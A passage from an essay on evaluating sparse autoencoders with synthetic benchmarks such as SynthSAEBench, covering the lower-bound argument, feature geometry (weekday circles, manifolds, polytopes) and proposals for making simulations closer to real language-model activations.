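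The largest disadvantage for SAEs is that nobody can copy a language model's true features into a simulation the way the robotic-arm team copied its seven factors. An experimenter could try something similar with the chess model by counting how often each piece stands on each square in real games, and which placements occur together, then simulating activations with planted features that follow the same pattern. If the SAE design and settings that did best on the simulated activations also recovered the board best from the real chess model, that would be direct evidence that such simulations can guide the choice of SAE.

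## What a simulated result does and does not show about a real network

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer the best argument for testing SAEs on planted features. SAEs are designed on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions. The data in SynthSAEBench satisfies that assumption by construction, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may be false. They call this a lower-bound test because it sets a minimum that any good design should meet.

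### The premises of the lower-bound argument

An SAE that does poorly on simulated data will probably also do poorly on a real network if three conditions hold. The simulated data must satisfy the SAE's assumptions, which they do. The experimenters must train the SAE about as well as they would on a real model. Finally, the simulation must be no harder than a real network in any way that affects the result.

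The simulation is easier than a real network in several ways. Its activations contain no noise, and its rarest feature fires on one input in 2,000. By contrast, a feature that fires once in ten million tokens would appear only about 50 times in the 500 million tokens Korznikov and colleagues used to train SAEs on Gemma. But the argument could fail if the simulation is harder in even one way, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that nobody knows how to set the number of features, or their correlations, hierarchies and overlaps, to match a language model.

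### Where the simulation could be harder

The planted directions are nearly random. In 768 dimensions, a feature overlaps with its nearest neighbour by about 0.15 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion random features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. In 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion features would overlap by less than 0.1.

Interference also depends on how many features are active at once. By the √(k/D) estimate, 34 active features in 768 dimensions interfere as much as 102 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, or about 270 in 6,000. If a real model has fewer active features on a typical token than the equivalent number for its dimensions, the simulation is harder than the real model in this respect.

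Feature directions in real networks may not be random. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports that latents in SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection lie closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar clustering in an SAE trained on the image model DINOv2, as well as pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts.

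Clustered features would be harder to separate than the planted ones, so the simulation would be too easy. However, absorption also makes latents point in similar directions, so the clusters may come from the SAEs and not from the networks. A trained network might also limit interference by keeping features that often fire together far apart. There is no sign of this in the DINOv2 latents, where those that fired together more often had slightly more similar directions (a correlation of 0.28), though Fel and colleagues note that reconstruction methods may produce some of this correlation on their own.

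The recommended SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are planted features, and nobody knows the ratio for language models. What an SAE can recover also depends on how often the features without a latent fire. Peng and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that an undersized SAE recovers a feature if its firing rate exceeds, by a constant factor, the combined rate of all the features too rare to get a latent. In SynthSAEBench, 12,288 features have no latent. Even if each fired at the minimum rate of 0.0005, their combined rate would be 6.1 firings per input, whereas the most common feature has a rate of only 0.4.

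The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee recovery of any feature in the benchmark. SAEs could still recover features, since Peng and colleagues recovered far more in simulations than the theorem guarantees. But some of the failures on SynthSAEBench may come from how many features the SAEs had to leave out and how often those features fired.

The chosen firing rates look reasonable by the best available measure. They fall from 0.4 to 0.0005 over 16,384 features, an average slope of −0.69 with rate and rank both on logarithmic scales. Michaud and colleagues measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 for latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs. However, latents may fire at different rates from the true features, because absorption and mixing affect when latents fire.

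Michaud and colleagues also mention a highly speculative estimate, based on how quickly language models improve with size, which implies slopes between −1.07 and −1.34. If 16,384 features follow a slope of −0.69, the rarest three quarters account for about 36% of all firings. At −1.07 they account for 10%, and at −1.34 for 2%. If the steeper estimates are right, the features a narrow SAE leaves out account for a much smaller share of firings in a real network than in the benchmark.

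None of this shows that SynthSAEBench is harder than a language model overall. The best way to find out whether its settings cause the failures is to relax them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied several settings and found much the same ranking of designs, but the lower-bound argument depends on whether SAEs fail, not on how they rank. A more useful test would combine 16,384 latents, 1,536 dimensions and no hierarchies. If SAEs still failed there, the simulation's settings would be unlikely to be the cause.

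### How much a pass or a failure should change our minds

Failing an easy test is stronger evidence about whether a method works on real networks than passing it is. This table shows why, using invented probabilities and a 50% chance, before the test, that the method works.

| | Simulation no harder than reality | Simulation harder in some respect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the method works on real networks | 95% | 50% |
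| Chance of passing if it doesn't | 60% | 30% |
| Confidence that it works, after a pass | 61% | 63% |
| Confidence that it works, after a failure | 11% | 42% |

In the first column, many methods that don't work on real networks still pass because the data satisfy their assumptions, so a pass raises confidence in a method only from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60) = 61%. A failure lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40) = 11%, because few working methods fail. In the second column, half of the working methods fail, so a failure lowers confidence only to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.70) = 42%.

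Someone who thinks the two columns are equally likely should lower their confidence to 33% after a failure. This is still a substantial drop, so the lower-bound argument provides some evidence even if we doubt its main premise.

Passing a second test would raise confidence most if that test made different assumptions from the first. With the probabilities in the first column, two independent passes would raise confidence to 71%. But if both simulations plant each feature as a single direction, a method that passed the first because of that assumption would probably pass the second too.

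### Patterns that also appear in language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that the benchmark is realistic because it reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs for language models. This is weaker evidence than five successful predictions, because the designers knew which results would look realistic and could adjust many settings in their generator. Even if they chose none of those settings with the patterns in mind, less realistic data might have given the same results.

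| Pattern in language models | What happens on other simulated data |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs do well on quality scores but reconstruct poorly | Matryoshka SAEs were not the best design on two datasets without hierarchies |
| Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do badly on quality scores | On Choi and colleagues' data, reconstruction and recovery were both good with equal firing rates and both bad with very unequal ones |
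| SAE latents are worse classifiers than supervised probes | Likely on almost any data, since probes learn from labels |
| A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision | Likely wherever feature directions overlap |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform about equally | Both failed to about the same extent on Korznikov and colleagues' data |

We learn little about real networks from the results for probes and for L0, because most simulations would produce them. The near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK is also weak evidence, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's training to suit the simulated data, and because JumpReLU did clearly better at an L0 of 20 when Korznikov and colleagues ran both designs on the same benchmark.

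The Matryoshka and matching pursuit patterns are more informative because other simulated data don't reproduce them. They suggest that SynthSAEBench resembles language models more closely than simpler datasets do, perhaps because of its hierarchies or its narrow SAEs. But Matryoshka's lead on real models depends partly on metrics that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found unreliable. The correlations in that audit, however, varied between versions of the simulated model.

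There is evidence that some differences between existing designs appear both on SynthSAEBench and in language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude more broadly that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models, but the evidence doesn't yet show that a new design that performs best on the benchmark will also perform best on a real network.

### Features with more than one dimension

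Both arguments are weaker if real features are not single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A place's location could split into latitude and longitude if the two are independent. A dog's breed could split into a separate feature for each breed, because a dog has only one breed.

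They first grouped SAE latents with similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in calendar order. Changing these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B altered the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so the models use them.

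An SAE has no single latent for such a circle. Two latents that fire together could describe a point on it, but the sparsity penalty discourages this, so Engels and colleagues expect the SAE to spread many latents around the plane. A score based on one latent per feature would count that as a failure.

More recent work suggests that weekday representations may be simpler than the circle they appear to form. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points between two days represent anything in the model. When they moved an early-layer activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at a constant speed, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly between days. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary text, weekday activations fell into seven clusters with empty gaps between them.

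Time of day did not fill the gaps between the weekdays either. Mentioning an hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as mentioning an hour did. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it in another direction linked to time changed the prediction by one or two hours. The weekdays therefore look more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than a continuous ring.

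If this is right, seven latents, one for each day, would be a good description. An experimenter could plant something similar in SynthSAEBench by giving a "weekday" feature seven children that never fire together, but their directions would have to overlap much more than the current ones. If the seven directions were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days would be 51 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.62. At a recovery threshold of 0.8, a latent halfway between Monday and Tuesday would count as recovering both days.

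### Curved sets of directions

Other features may be continuous. Michaud and colleagues analyzed how an SAE might handle a feature manifold, a feature whose values form a curve or surface. They treat training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features. A feature that is a single direction needs one latent, and more would not help. A circle can keep benefiting from more latents because each new one can cover a smaller arc. If a circle has only four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, then representing a point at 45 degrees takes two latents active at about 0.71 each, which gives an L1 penalty of about 1.41. A latent pointing straight at it would give a penalty of only 1.

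When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the SAEs tiled the circle with latents, each covering part of it. Tiling a common manifold may lower the loss more than learning a rare feature, so an SAE may miss rare features. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a rate proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, the SAE uses a growing share of its latents for tiling as it gets larger. In a numerical example with one such manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

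However, the tiling stopped when the points also varied in strength, as real features probably do. The SAEs then used only about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is probably because a fixed threshold can't pick out the same arc at every strength. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires on points within 26 degrees of its direction at strength 1, within 63 degrees at strength 2, and never at strength 0.5.

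Michaud and colleagues leave open which case holds in real models. They suggest that α is about 0.5 to 0.7, based on the firing rates of the Gemma Scope latents. But their formula has 1 + α in the exponent, so the measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 would make α negative, in which case β could not be smaller than α. They also looked directly for latents that point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours, as latents tiling a manifold should. Few Gemma Scope latents had such close neighbours, and in one SAE those neighbours were dead, so the pairs weren't tiling anything. A larger share of latents had very close neighbours in an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, but these could be duplicates. The evidence so far suggests that tiling is not a major problem for language models.

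### Polytopes

Fel and colleagues depart further from single directions by proposing that a concept is a corner or region of a polytope, a flat-sided shape. Each attention head in a transformer outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, with weights that add up to 1. The possible averages fill a polytope whose corners are some of those vectors, and adding the outputs of several heads adds points from several polytopes. The activation for one patch of a rabbit photo might combine a mixture of animal landmarks with a mixture of positions and a mixture of depths.

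Fel and colleagues prove that attention outputs have this form, but MLP layers also contribute to activations. Their evidence from DINOv2 is preliminary, as they acknowledge. Straight lines between two patches' activations quickly left the region that real activations occupy, while paths made of short steps between neighbouring activations stayed close to it. Mixtures of about ten landmarks per image also reconstructed the activations at least as well as an SAE. This is less impressive if the landmarks are chosen separately for each image, because the SAE must use the same dictionary for every image.

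A recovery test on such data would need more than the activations from one layer, because different sets of polytopes can produce the same activations. A square, for example, is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment, and also a single polytope with four corners. An SAE that found two concepts and one that found four could both be right. Fel and colleagues suggest that attention weights and earlier layers may show which description is correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add polytopes to their generator by letting sibling features share a total strength instead of excluding one another.

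### Bringing simulations closer to real networks

Fitting the generator's settings to real activations can narrow the gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for the length of the activations. An experimenter could set the firing rates without treating latents as true features by training one SAE on real activations and another of the same design on simulated ones. They would then adjust the generator until the two SAEs match in how quickly latent firing rates fall, how close neighbouring latents are, and how much variance the SAEs explain at each L0. If several generators fit equally well, the experimenter should test new designs on all of them.

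When no measurement can determine a setting, a study can draw it at random for each dataset. Hennig notes that this may make a result apply to a wider range of conditions, but that averaging over random settings can hide how much the result depends on them. The study should therefore also report how the score changes with each setting.

Researchers can also build simulations on different theories of features and check which one produces SAE training most like that on language models, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose. Michaud and colleagues' search for tiling is a small example. They worked out what tiling would look like, then looked for it in trained SAEs. A broader comparison could include theories in which features are single directions, rings or polytopes.

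Another approach is to plant a known direction in real activations. An experimenter could add a random direction to one in every thousand of Gemma's activations, train an SAE on the result, and check whether any latent matches the planted direction. Repeating this at different strengths and rates would show how strong and how common a feature must be for the SAE to find it. The rest of each activation would be real, so the experimenter would not have to guess how other features overlap. But the planted feature would have no role in the model's computation, and it would still be a single direction.

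*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) comes close to this approach by using sentences whose contents are known. Each concept pairs a grammatical role with a word, such as "actor" as the subject. TopK SAEs reconstructed the sentence representations well, but their latents matched the concepts less closely than those of SAEs trained with the concept labels. The paper describes this gap as expected, since nothing in a TopK SAE's training specifies which concepts to learn. Its latents might also correctly describe the sentences using other concepts.

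The most convincing support for a simulation would be a result that it predicted before anyone measured it. Peng and colleagues did something similar with a theory when they predicted that many features of small SAEs would persist in larger ones. They found that 70% did, but "many" is so vague that 40% might have seemed to confirm the prediction equally well. Researchers could use a simulation to predict a specific number by measuring what share of directions persists as SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench get larger. They could publish that figure, then repeat the measurement on a language model's residual stream.

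Matching pursuit was the only design whose reconstruction improved when the simulation had fewer dimensions. If the same is true in language models, its advantage in reconstruction should be largest in models with few dimensions. Researchers could test this on the Pythia models, which range from 512 to more than 4,000 dimensions. Larger models may also have more features, which could obscure the trend, but an advantage that grew with the number of dimensions would be evidence against the simulation as a model of real networks.
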